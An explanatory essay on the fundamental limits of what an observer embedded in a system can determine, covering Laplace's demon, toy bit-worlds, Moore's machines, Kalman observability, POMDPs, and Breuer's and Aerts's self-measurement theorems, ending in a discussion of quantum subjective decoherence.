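# What an Observer Inside a System Cannot Determine

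## What it means to observe a system from inside it

An embedded observer is a physical part of a larger system and holds records about that system. Examples include a thermometer in a room and an astronomer in a galaxy. Anything such an observer learns must end up as a feature of its own physical state, such as the height of a column of mercury, ink in a notebook or a pattern in a brain. Physicists, philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have each asked what an embedded observer can never find out.

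Physicists usually describe the world as if they stood outside it, as Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) point out in *The View from Within*, so the question is easy to overlook.

### Laplace's demon

The most famous outside view comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the situation of everything in the universe at one instant, and can do the mathematics. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

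Laplace thought that astronomy gave people a faint idea of this power. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would shift the date, and the comet came back in 1759. But Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he had described.

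Laplace did not explain how his demon gets its data, and for his purposes he did not need to. The demon knows the state of the universe without taking up room in it or disturbing what it observes. An embedded observer has neither advantage. It must interact with an object to learn about it, and the interaction alters both, as Svozil (2016) stresses in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*. It must then store the result in matter that is itself part of the universe under study. Laplace wrote as though better science would keep narrowing the gap between our knowledge and the demon's without ever closing it. Better science may be unable to narrow part of that gap, and identifying which part requires a more exact vocabulary.

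### States, laws and records

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment. For a box of classical particles, it consists of the position and momentum of every particle. The whole system is the observer and everything else in the model. A law connects the states of the whole system at different times. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) represents a deterministic law as a function that takes the state at one time and returns exactly one state for any later time. An indeterministic law returns probabilities for several possible later states.

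An observer's record is the feature of its physical state that carries its evidence. Because the observer is part of the system, the system's state fixes the observer's state, which in turn fixes the record. The record is therefore a function r of the system's state, where r(s) is the record the observer would hold if the system were in state s. Two states s and t are indistinguishable when r(s) = r(t). Grouping together all the states that would produce the same record puts every possible state in exactly one set.

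Information can be lost in two steps. The step from the whole system to the observer discards everything outside the observer. The step from the observer's full state to its record may lose more, because the record need not capture everything that happens inside the observer. For example, Gonda and colleagues study observers made of classical particles, whose record may be only the particles' positions. Two states of such an observer with the same positions but different momenta then count as the same evidence.

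An observer inside a system does not need a mind. In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) give a pointer on a scale as an example of an observer.

### A world of three bits

A world of three bits, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, has eight possible states, from 000 to 111. Suppose A is the observer and its value is its record. Record 0 is compatible with 000, 001, 010 and 011, and record 1 with 100, 101, 110 and 111. Either record leaves four states possible, and those four include every combination of B and C, so the record is evidence about A but not about B or C.

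Observer A has to interact with B to learn about it. Suppose that A starts at 0 and the law then flips A exactly when B is 1. Written in the order ABC, the four possible starting states are 000, 001, 010 and 011, and they become 000, 001, 110 and 111. If A is now 1, the state must be 110 or 111, so B must be 1. C could still be 0 or 1.

The record settled B in that example only because A's starting value was known. Had A started at an unknown value, a final 1 could have come from A = 0 with B = 1, or from A = 1 with B = 0. The record would again leave four states open and B undecided, although the physical mark in A is the same. Gonda and colleagues therefore hold that a record alone does not determine what an observer knows. The observer must also know which interaction took place and which starting states were possible. They assume the observer has this background knowledge, which need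 not be stored in the record. If a limit remains under that assumption, it cannot be attributed to ignorance of the laws.

If the interaction runs one step further, again with A starting at 0, the law also flips A if C is 1. A record of 1 then leaves two possible states, 101 and 110. The observer can tell that B and C differ, but not what either of them is. It had the value of B after the first step and lost it in the second. An earlier reading counts as evidence only while some trace of it remains in the observer's present state, and a one-bit observer can retain very little.

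### Determining and inferring

A record determines the answer to a question when, given the known laws, only one answer is compatible with the record. After the first interaction above, record 1 determines B but not C.

Computer scientists arrived at much the same definition while working on practical problems. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, built a general framework for reasoning about what the processors in a network know. In work of this kind, such as *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025), a processor knows a fact when the fact holds in every situation that the processor cannot distinguish from the actual one. Under this definition, a processor knows everything that follows from its evidence, however long it would take to work out. The definition is therefore a poor description of thinking,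 but it is useful for finding limits, because an observer cannot work out anything it does not know in this sense, however long it thinks.

An observer whose record allows several answers may still infer one of them, meaning that he has good grounds for preferring it. Laplace gives an example with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white. Someone about to draw from the third urn, without knowing which urn holds the black balls, should give black a probability of one third. If he learns that the first urn holds white balls, the probability rises to one half. If he learns that the second does too, black is certain. His evidence determines the answer only at this last stage, and any inference he makes earlier could be reasonable but wrong.

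Logicians draw the same line between entailment, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive support, where they make it more or less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* sets out the standard theory of inductive support. Nearly all of science consists of inductive inference, including the discovery of the laws that the definition of "determine" takes as known. An observer may therefore still have a rational opinion about something the record doesn't determine. Whether they do depends on how the evidence can change the probabilities.

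### When evidence cannot move the odds

Let h₁ and h₂ be two hypotheses and e a record. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis once the record is in:

P(h₁ | e) = P(e | h₁) × P(h₁) / P(e)

Write the same line for h₂ and divide the first by the second. The term P(e) cancels, which leaves

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The left side is the odds after the evidence, and the last bracket is the odds before it. The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the record was under each hypothesis. The evidence affects the odds only through this ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* treats this as a general law of the subject.

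If h₁ and h₂ give every possible record the same probability, the likelihood ratio is always 1, so the odds after any amount of evidence equal the prior odds. Indistinguishable states are the simplest example. In the three-bit world, after A has copied B, the states 110 and 111 both produce record 1 with certainty. If the observer started with odds of 4 to 1 that C is 0, those odds are still 4 to 1 after the observer reads record 1.

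The condition is stricter than it looks, because "every possible record" includes records of long series of observations, and two hypotheses can agree about each observation taken singly but differ about the series. For example, one hypothesis might be that someone tosses a fair coin twice, and another that he tosses it once and reports the result twice. Each report has probability 1/2 of being heads on either hypothesis. But two heads in a row have probability 1/4 on the first and 1/2 on the second, so observing them reduces odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis to 2 to 1.

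The rule also preserves only the ratio between the probabilities of indistinguishable hypotheses. If three hypotheses have probabilities of 40, 10 and 50 per cent, and a record rules out the third, the first two rise to 80 and 20 per cent. The observer is now much more confident in the first hypothesis, but the odds favouring it over the second, from which it is indistinguishable, are still 4 to 1.

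The 4 to 1 may rest on simplicity, or on how often such things happen elsewhere, and it may be reasonable. The rule implies only that the observer's records will never correct it if it is wrong.

### Determinism and predictability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines the world as deterministic if, given the way things are at a time, the way things go afterwards is fixed by natural law. This differs from predictability, which concerns what somebody can work out. Laplace's demon obscures this difference because it already has the state and need only apply the laws to it. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish the two by asking where the predictor is. Determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything, but it does not imply that any subsystem inside the universe could.

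An observer inside a deterministic world may be unable to predict even its own next record. Consider a world of three bits, A, B and C, in which at each step A takes the value of B, B takes the value of C, and C takes the old value of A. Starting from 010, the world goes to 100, then 001, then back to 010, and repeats this cycle forever. Someone outside who sees 010 can predict every later state. The observer A, whose record is 0, cannot determine its next record even with perfect knowledge of the law, because that record will be whatever B is now. An observer can also predict its own record in an indeterministic world, for example if A flips at every step while C changes at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite agents inside the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all".

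Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that in a Newtonian universe, even an observer much larger than a single bit could not predict a later event from local facts alone, however many it collected. For any collection of past events and any later event, Newton's equations have some solutions that contain both and others that contain the collection without the later event, because an object outside the collection could always interfere. The prediction follows only if one adds that the collection is everything there is, which local facts cannot establish. The observer in the three-bit example had this information as background knowledge, since it knew that its world contains three bits. In relativity, the speed of light also keeps part of the relevant state out of reach.

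Ismael's argument is sound about determination, but it does not apply to inference. Clairaut did not know whether his list of planets was complete, and it wasn't, because Uranus, then undiscovered, was also pulling on the comet. He inferred that nothing else had much effect, and he was nearly right.

Rummens and Cuypers make the stronger claim that a predictor inside the system fails even with unlimited precision and computing power if it must reveal its prediction to a device that does the opposite. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that this puzzle has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The dispute is about self-reference, and the distinction between determinism and predictability holds whichever side is right.

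### Where the limits come from

Gonda and colleagues use the term "epistemic horizon" for a fundamental limit on what an observer can learn. Such limits have several unrelated causes. An object may have internal states that do not affect the result of any test the observer can run. A part of a system may have too few states to record every state of the whole. A question may concern the observer's own answer, so that giving the answer changes which answer is right. The interaction that produces a record may disturb the object. Signals from some events can never reach the observer. Fankhauser and colleagues list other possible causes, including laws that involve genuine chance, two kinds of matter that never interact, and an upper bound on how much information a region of space can hold.

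Chaos, imprecise instruments and limited computing power also restrict what an observer can find out, but these limits are practical. Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system, so a forecast soon fails, but a more precise instrument always extends the forecast. If the error doubles every hour, for example, halving the initial error makes the forecast last an hour longer. Faster computers similarly help with calculations that take too long. Better instruments and faster computers would not help the three-bit observer that has never interacted with C, because its record would be the same whether C were 0 or 1.

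## Hidden states that no sequence of tests can reveal

The three-bit observer could not learn the value of C because it had never interacted with C. But even an observer that knows the law an object follows and can test the object as often as it likes may still be unable to determine which state the object started in. This can happen even to an experimenter who stands outside the object and keeps perfect notes. An observer inside the same world as the object faces the same limit if it can learn about the object only by acting on it and observing its output.

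### Moore's machines

The American mathematician Edward Moore studied this problem in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of states. At each step the experimenter gives the machine an input, and the machine moves to a new state that depends only on the input and the old state. It also displays an output that depends only on its current state. The experimenter knows the complete table of states, moves and outputs, but not which state the machine starts in.

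Moore proved that in some of these machines a test exists to distinguish any two states, yet no test on a single machine is sure to identify the starting state. Four states are enough for this to happen:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter can recognise state 4 at once, because no other state displays a 1. Input 0 distinguishes state 1 from state 2, because it takes the machine from state 1 to state 4, which displays a 1, but from state 2 to state 1, which displays a 0. Input 1 distinguishes state 1 from state 3, because it takes the machine from state 1 to state 3, which displays a 0, but from state 3 to state 4, which displays a 1. Either input distinguishes state 2 from state 3.

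Now suppose the display reads 0, so the machine may be in state 1, 2 or 3. If the experimenter's first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both go to state 4, and the machine then behaves identically whichever of the two it started in. If the first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both go to state 3 and become indistinguishable in the same way. The test that separates 1 from 2 therefore makes it impossible to separate 1 from 3, and vice versa, so the experimenter can never establish that the machine started in state 1. He can identify a start in state 2 only if his first input is 0, and a start in state 3 only if it is 1.

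The machine's present state is much easier to find. After input 0, a display of 1 means the machine is now in state 4, and a display of 0 means it is in state 1. After input 1, a display of 1 means state 4, and a display of 0 means state 3. The experimenter can therefore identify the present state after a single input, and with the table he can predict everything the machine will do afterwards. Prediction (learning the state after a measurement) succeeds here, but retrodiction (learning the state before it) fails.

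A second machine in the same starting state would remove the limit. The experimenter could give input 0 to one machine and input 1 to the other. If the starting state was 1, the displays would read 1 and 0. If it was 2, they would read 0 and 0, and if it was 3, they would read 1 and 1. *Computational universes* notes that Moore distinguished the "intrinsic" case, in which the experimenter has only one machine, from the case in which he has as many identical copies as he likes.

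The limit also depends on states merging, which happens when an input sends two different states to the same state. If states never merged, and for any two states some test told them apart, the experimenter could find the starting state by testing the candidates a pair at a time and ruling out at least one each time. Moore's result therefore applies to some machines, not all. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) summarises the research that followed Moore as showing that it is impossible to determine the initial state of an automaton. That is too strong, since a machine might display the number of its state.

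Machines with even fewer states can have the property if they have more inputs. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes one with three states and the inputs 1, 2 and 3. Each input tests whether the machine is in the state with that number. The machine outputs 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, then moves to that state either way. An output of 0 leaves two possible starting states, and the machine keeps no trace of which was right. David Finkelstein, who rediscovered Moore's paper, named the effect "computational complementarity", after the quantum complementarity that Moore had set out to model.

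### States that no test separates

Extra copies of a machine do not help an observer distinguish two states that would produce the same outputs under every possible series of inputs. Calude and colleagues call such states equivalent. One of their examples is a machine with two states that both display 0, and no input moves it from one state to the other. It behaves identically to a one-state machine that always displays 0. They prove that merging the equivalent states of any machine produces the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and that this smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states.

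An experimenter with the table can find equivalent states without trying infinitely many tests. He groups the states by output, splits a group whenever some input sends its members to different groups, and stops when no group splits. States left in the same group are equivalent. In the four-state machine, the first groups are {4} and {1, 2, 3}. Input 0 sends states 1 and 3 to state 4 but sends state 2 to state 1, so state 2 splits off. Input 1 sends state 1 to state 3 and state 3 to state 4, so states 1 and 3 also split. A machine with n states allows at most n − 1 splits, so the procedure always ends.

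If no sequence of tests can distinguish certain states, the experimenter can never tell from the records which of them the machine is in. Someone who can observe only the machine's behaviour may still prefer the smallest machine that fits it, but that preference rests on simplicity, and the real device might have redundant parts.

### Position, velocity and Kalman's test

Engineers face the same problem with systems whose states are lists of numbers, such as the position and speed of an aircraft. Around 1960 the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman gave a test for the linear case. The state x is a list of n numbers, the law is x(t + 1) = A x(t), and the instrument reads y(t) = C x(t), where A and C are matrices that the observer knows. Successive readings are then

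y(0) = C x(0)

y(1) = CA x(0)

y(2) = CA² x(0)

and so on. Stack the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ on top of one another. The readings determine the starting state exactly when the stacked matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent. If the rank is lower, there is some list of numbers v, not all zero, that the stacked matrix turns into zeros. The starting states x(0) and x(0) + v then give the same readings. Continuing to measure does not help, because by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem Aⁿ and all higher powers are combinations of the lower ones, so any further rows would repeat what the matrix already contains.

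The state of a body moving in a line at constant velocity is its position p and velocity v. At each step p increases by v, and v stays the same, so A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). If the instrument measures position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the readings determine both p and v. For example, positions of 5 and then 8 imply a velocity of 3.

If the instrument measures velocity instead, C and CA are both (0, 1), so the rank is only 1. Two bodies that start at positions 5 and 100, both with velocity 3, give the same reading of 3 forever. Similarly, a passenger in a sealed van with a working speedometer can work out how far he has gone, but not where he is unless he knows where he started.

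The position is hidden here because it has no effect on the velocity. If the body is attached to a spring, so that v decreases by kp at each step for some positive number k, then CA becomes (−k, 1) and the rank is 2. Position now affects velocity, so two velocity readings from the same instrument reveal the position.

Many engineering systems also have inputs, such as the thrust of an engine. In Kalman's setting, the observer knows the inputs and can calculate and subtract what they add to the readings. His choice of inputs therefore does not affect which starting states he can distinguish. Moore's trade-off between tests cannot arise from the choice of inputs in such a system, although a state can still be permanently hidden.

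### Belief states

Kalman's test assumes exact measurements and a deterministic law. Computer scientists drop both assumptions in the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and possible observations. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to s′, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent then observes o. A reward for each state and action defines the agent's goal.

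The agent's belief state b gives the probability of each state of the world in the light of everything the agent has done and seen. After each action and observation, the agent updates it by Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) = k × O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state of the world, the factor O adjusts the prediction to fit the observation, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. The belief state contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to predicting the future, so the agent can discard the history and keep only the belief state.

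In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The agent starts with even odds. One report of "left" raises the probability of left to 85 per cent, two raise it to about 97 per cent, and three to over 99 per cent. The reports never strictly determine where the tiger is, but the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes by listening more times.

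Suppose instead that the tiger has a 10 per cent chance of switching doors before each report. More listening is still worthwhile at first, but the agent's confidence never rises above about 97.7 per cent, however many reports agree, because each possible switch adds uncertainty as the report removes some.

If orange and white tigers sound the same, an agent cannot learn the tiger's color by listening. Opening the door would reveal it, so whether an uncertainty is permanent depends on all the actions available to the agent. In general, further observation cannot change the odds between two states if, under every plan of action, each sequence of observations has the same probability from either state.

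Moore's four-state machine fits this framework, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. After input 0 and a display of 1, the belief state assigns probability 1 to state 4. It doesn't record whether the machine started in state 1 or 3, which an agent that cares only about the future doesn't need to know. If the agent's reward depended on naming the starting state, the model would have to include the starting state in its description of the present state, and the belief state would stay divided between the two possibilities forever.

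### When the law is unknown

These results all assume that the observer knows how the system works. Moore's second theorem is about an experimenter who lacks this knowledge. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish them from the original machine.

A finite experiment produces a finite list of moves and outputs, which might be the machine's whole table or only part of a larger one. A device that has displayed 0 for a thousand steps may have a single state, or it may be counting the steps and display a 1 on the next. Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, concludes that finite observations can set a lower bound on the number of a system's states but never an upper bound.

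The theorem does not apply if the experimenter already knows an upper bound on the number of states. There are only finitely many tables with, say, at most ten states and a given set of inputs and outputs. Any two that behave differently give different outputs on some finite test, so enough tests on fresh copies would leave only one possible behaviour. Without a bound, the experimenter faces something close to the problem of induction and can infer the law but not determine it.

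### Fields's black boxes

Fields applies the second theorem to an observer whose "machine" is its whole environment. The observer has only a series of recorded outcomes, with no list of the objects around it. Suppose it carries only a Geiger counter. It will typically record a 3 both one metre from a 100-microcurie cobalt source and two metres from a 400-microcurie caesium source. A distance sensor might help to separate the two cases, but any finite set of instruments could always miss some further difference. Fields concludes that the observer cannot demonstrate from any finite series of outcomes that they all came from the same physical thing.

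*Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) gives another example, a metre stick that outputs 1 when it touches an object one metre high and 0 when it touches any other object. An observer that receives only these outputs cannot tell one object that changes height from two objects of different heights that take turns touching the stick. To say that a single object has changed, an observer must identify it by features that stay fixed while others vary. People identify a coffee cup by its size, shape and colour, for example, and treat its location and contents as its changing state.

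The same work defines a black box as a system about which observers can know only a finite list of inputs and outputs; anything more is hypothesis. It then argues for a "no-boundary theorem", which states that if the observable world contains a black box, the observable world is itself a black box. If it were not, Fields reasons, some observable feature of the world would be separate from the box, meaning that every state of the box was independent of that feature. Establishing this would require the box's complete table, and Moore's second theorem rules out obtaining it. Fields's argument implies that no finite series of tests could prove an engineer's usual assumption that neither his own heartbeat nor the phase of the Moon affects the device on his workbench.

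The proof conflates being separate from the box with being known to be separate, but a feature may be separate even if nobody can establish that it is. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that observers cannot determine where a box ends, and leaves open whether the world has separate parts. Fields allows people to hypothesise that it does. But he also says that the theorem should lead us to expect violations of Bell's inequality, a limit on correlations that quantum experiments exceed. That does not follow, because being unable to rule out a connection between two things is no reason to expect one.

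Most of these conclusions also hold for an observer outside the system. The engineer is outside his device, yet he cannot put an upper bound on the number of its states or prove that the Moon has no effect on it. The argument requires only a finite record and an unknown law. Fields derives the finite record from physics. Recording one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature), or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, so a physical observer with finite energy can record only finitely many bits, whether inside the system or outside it.

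The engineer can ask for a second device, restart the first one, or open the case. An observer inside a system cannot do any of this to their whole environment, so if it merges states as Moore's machine does, they have no second copy to test. Copies of smaller things are easier to get, but as Fields points out, no finite series of matching outputs proves that two black boxes have the same table. The two-machine solution to Moore's puzzle works only for someone who already knows that the machines are the same and started in the same state.

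Fields also draws a conclusion about the observer itself, which does depend on the observer being inside the system. He considers a closed system of two black boxes, where each box is the other's whole environment and remembers only the inputs and outputs that have passed between them. He concludes that neither box can determine the other's behaviour, or even its own next output, even if the whole system is deterministic. This holds only if the observer doesn't already know the law. The one-bit observer that flipped at every step could predict its own next record because it knew the law.

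In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue more generally that giving one component of a system more capacity to observe or represent the rest can never produce a complete representation of the whole system. Their argument uses a generic model of physical interaction.

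## Why a part of a system cannot record the state of the whole

Thomas Breuer, a philosopher of physics then at Cambridge, proved a similar limit with a much simpler argument in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He showed that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. Unlike Moore's second theorem, which depended on the experimenter not knowing the machine's table, Breuer's result holds even for an observer that knows every law of nature.

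### The theorem

The argument uses two maps. One of them, R, takes each state of the whole system to the state of the observer within it. In the three-bit world with observer A, for example, R(101) = 1. R keeps the observer's full physical state, not just its record, so the theorem holds even if the observer uses every detail of its own state as evidence.

The map I assigns to each observer state o the set I(o) of states of the whole that an observer in state o regards as possible. If I(o) contained only one state, the observer would know the exact state of the whole.

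An observer's conclusion about the present must agree with the state the observer is in when it draws the conclusion, so I(o) can contain a state w only if R(w) = o. For example, an observer in state 1 cannot correctly conclude that the world is now in state 001, because in 001 the observer is in state 0.

The theorem also assumes that the observer's state is the same in at least two different states of the whole, w and w′, so that R(w) = R(w′). In the three-bit world, 100 and 101 are such a pair.

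To distinguish w from w′, the observer needs a state o₁ that is compatible with w and rules out w′, and a state o₂ that is compatible with w′ and rules out w. The proof that it cannot have both takes four steps:

1. I(o₁) contains w, so by the consistency condition o₁ = R(w).
2. I(o₂) contains w′, so o₂ = R(w′).
3. R(w) = R(w′), so o₁ and o₂ are the same state.
4. I(o₁) contains w and I(o₂) does not, but they are now the same set, which is a contradiction.

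No choice of I avoids this, so interpreting the evidence differently would not help. *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* (Mayburov, 2008) states the theorem and adds that at least one such pair exists for any nontrivial observer and surroundings.

The proof does not depend on the kind of state. For classical particles, R keeps the positions and momenta of the observer's own particles and drops those of all other particles. Quantum mechanics uses a different R, but the four steps are the same. The proof also assumes no law of motion, because both maps concern a single moment, so it holds whether the world reached its present state by a deterministic law or by chance.

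The consistency condition does not apply to conclusions about the past, since the observer may have been in a different state then. For instance, an observer that swaps states with an object ends up holding the object's full earlier state.

### Is it only a matter of size?

*Quantum Measurements, Information and Dual States Representations* (Mayburov, 2000) explains the theorem by counting degrees of freedom, the independent ways a system can vary. The observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole system, so it cannot describe the whole completely.

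For finite systems, counting states is enough to show that a part cannot record the state of the whole. An observer of n bits has 2ⁿ states. If there are m more bits outside it, the whole has 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states, and each observer state is compatible with 2ᵐ of them. This is true however large the observer is. An observer of a million bits has room to store the value of a single outside bit, but the whole also includes the observer's own million bits, so it still has twice as many states as the observer.

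Counting states does not rule out a complete record in an infinite system. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that a line has as many points as a plane, so an observer described by one real number has as many possible states as a world described by two. An infinite observer can even contain a complete copy of its world. Suppose the world is an endless row of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, and the observer consists of the even-numbered bits. In some states of this world, every bit has a copy at twice its position, so b₂ equals b₁, b₄ equals b₂, b₆ equals b₃, and so on. The observer then holds the value of every bit in the world, including its own.

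If b₁ flips and all the other bits stay the same, the observer's state doesn't change, but its copy of b₁ is now wrong. So the theorem holds in this world too, even though the observer has as many states as the whole. The observer may have a perfect description of the whole, but it cannot determine that the description is perfect.

### When some states are impossible

If a law of nature guaranteed that every bit in the row matched its copy, the flipped state would be impossible and the observer could determine the state of the whole. The theorem depends heavily on its assumption that the observer's state is the same in two *possible* states of the whole.

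The assumption can fail if the observer's starting state is known. In the three-bit world, A started at 0 and copied B. If C did not exist, the only possible states afterwards would be 00 and 11, so A's value would determine the state of the whole. In general, an observer of n bits that starts blank can record the state of the whole if there are at most n bits outside it.

Ordinary measurements work like this, and the theorem does not rule them out. But the observer has to know that it started blank. If that knowledge rests on its present memories, there are other possible states in which it has the same memories but they are false. If the knowledge is instead part of the background that Gonda and colleagues allow their observers, the limit no longer applies in this example. In classical physics, then, the theorem mainly shows that an observer's present state cannot guarantee its own accuracy.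 People who infer that their notebooks are reliable are usually right, even though a notebook full of errors could look exactly the same.

The law itself may also reduce the number of possible states. Suppose that in a world of two bits, A and B, B takes the value of A at each step, while A stays the same. After one step, all four starting states have become 00 or 11, so A determines the state of the whole. As with Moore's machine, the observer knows the present state but cannot determine the past one, because B's old value has been overwritten. A reversible law never merges two states, so if every state was possible at the start, every state remains possible.

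### Asking a second observer

A second observer outside the system could measure the whole system, including the first observer, and find out what the first observer could not. It might send the first observer a report, but the report would describe the system as it was before the report arrived. The first observer would also have to trust the report, because a false one could leave the first observer in the same state as a true one.

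The second observer and everything it has just measured form a larger system, and Breuer's theorem applies to that system too. Adding a third observer would only create the same problem for a still larger system. Building the second observer into the first, as a part that monitors the rest, does not help either, as Fields and colleagues argue.

A theory could still be true of the entire universe. Observers could test it on one system after another, each time from outside the system, but none could check it against the complete state of the universe.

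### Aerts's argument about an observer's own reliability

Sven Aerts also argues, in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (2018), that no observer can know its own state completely. Aerts considers properties for which a test has a predetermined yes-or-no answer. An observer in state m tests a system in state s, and the observer's state afterwards indicates the outcome, o(s, m). The observation is perfect if the outcome is correct for every state of the system. This excludes a device stuck on "yes", which would sometimes be right without observing anything. Aerts also requires a perfect observer to have a reversed state, in which "yes" and "no" are switched, so that it can test for the opposite property.

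The system under test may be the observer itself. Suppose the observer can perfectly observe one of its own properties, a. Being a perfect observer of a is then another of its properties, and Aerts asks whether the observer can observe that perfectly too. He supposes that it can, and considers a reversed state in which it answers "no". If that answer is correct, he argues, the observer has just made a perfect observation, so it should have answered "yes". This resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Aerts concludes that an observer either cannot observe a perfectly or cannot observe that it does, and in both cases does not know its own state.

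The last step of the paradox is doubtful. A colour-blind man who reports that he cannot tell red from green is correct about his eyesight, but he still cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a correct "no" is an accurate observation of the observer's reliability about a, but it does not make the observer reliable about a. Aerts can get a contradiction more directly, because he requires every state of a self-observer to answer correctly and also requires some states to give reversed answers. But that contradiction comes from his definitions, and a real instrument need not satisfy both requirements.

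Breuer's proof requires something outside the observer, whereas Aerts's observer examines only itself. Breuer's proof does not require reversed states or perfect observation. Aerts thinks the two results agree closely. He accepts that real observers can, with high probability, observe many properties perfectly, and denies only that they can observe that they have succeeded. A second observer could confirm their success, but it would be equally unable to observe that its own observation had succeeded.

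Breuer's theorem applies to deterministic classical worlds, in which the laws and the starting state settle every outcome and the observer still cannot determine everything. Aerts's further conclusion, that some measurement outcomes must be uncertain in nature itself, therefore does not follow.

Svozil applies a similar diagonal argument to measurements directed at themselves. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves impossibility results for all devices that observe, predict or remember.

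### Correlations with the outside world

In quantum mechanics, an observer may be unable to determine the state of the whole even if it knows that it started blank. When an experimenter measures an electron's spin along the vertical, the result is always up or down. Before the measurement, the electron may be in a superposition of the two:

a₁|up⟩ + a₂|down⟩

The probabilities of the two results are |a₁|² and |a₂|². The numbers a₁ and a₂ may be negative or complex. Changing the sign of a₂ does not affect the probability of up or down, but it does affect the results of other measurements, such as measurements of the spin along a horizontal line.

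Suppose that an observer measures this spin, and that the interaction puts the observer in state O₁ if the spin is up and O₂ if it is down. The equations of quantum mechanics are linear, so a spin in a superposition leads to the joint state

a₁|up⟩|O₁⟩ + a₂|down⟩|O₂⟩

Physicists call such a state entangled because it does not separate into one state for the spin and another for the observer. The quantum version of R, the partial trace, keeps only what affects measurements on the observer alone. Here it gives O₁ with weight |a₁|² and O₂ with weight |a₂|², and loses the relative sign of a₁ and a₂.

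Three different joint states then leave the observer in the same state:

Ψ₊ = (|up⟩|O₁⟩ + |down⟩|O₂⟩)/√2

Ψ₋ = (|up⟩|O₁⟩ − |down⟩|O₂⟩)/√2

M = |up⟩|O₁⟩ in half of all runs, |down⟩|O₂⟩ in the other half

By Breuer's theorem, the observer cannot distinguish the three joint states. Its blank starting state does not help, because that same state leads to Ψ₊ if the spin was prepared with a plus sign and to Ψ₋ if it was prepared with a minus sign. The three joint states also give the same state for the spin taken alone. In classical physics, knowing the complete state of each part would be enough to know the state of the whole, but here it still leaves three possibilities.

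An outsider can distinguish these states by measuring the spin and the observer together. Mayburov describes a joint quantity, B, that is always +1 in Ψ₊, always −1 in Ψ₋, and +1 or −1 with equal probability in M. A single result of +1 is compatible with both Ψ₊ and M, so the outsider needs repeated runs. Under M, the probability that ten runs all give +1 is 1 in 1,024. The observer cannot measure B from inside, at least not together with the up-or-down spin, because quantum mechanics does not allow an exact measurement of both at once.

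Breuer concludes more generally that an observer cannot measure the EPR correlations between itself and an outside system. These correlations are named after Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen, who discussed pairs of entangled particles in 1935. An observer can measure them between two particles outside it. It can also measure the spin again to check that the result matches its record, but Ψ₊, Ψ₋ and M all predict a match, so this check cannot distinguish between them.

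### Subjective decoherence

Physicists rarely see the difference between a state like Ψ₊ and one like M outside carefully controlled experiments. Air molecules and light keep interacting with any large object, which spreads information about the relative sign into the surroundings, where nobody can recover it. This is called decoherence. Breuer pointed out that an observer inside the joint system loses the sign even without any surroundings, because the observer's own state doesn't contain it. The observer may therefore systematically mistake Ψ₊ for M. Breuer called this "subjective decoherence" because an outsider who measures B can still detect the difference.

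Subjective decoherence might seem to explain why measurements have single results. The state Ψ₊ contains both results, yet experimenters always report one. Each run in M has one result, so if Ψ₊ looks like M to an observer inside the system, perhaps nothing remains to explain.

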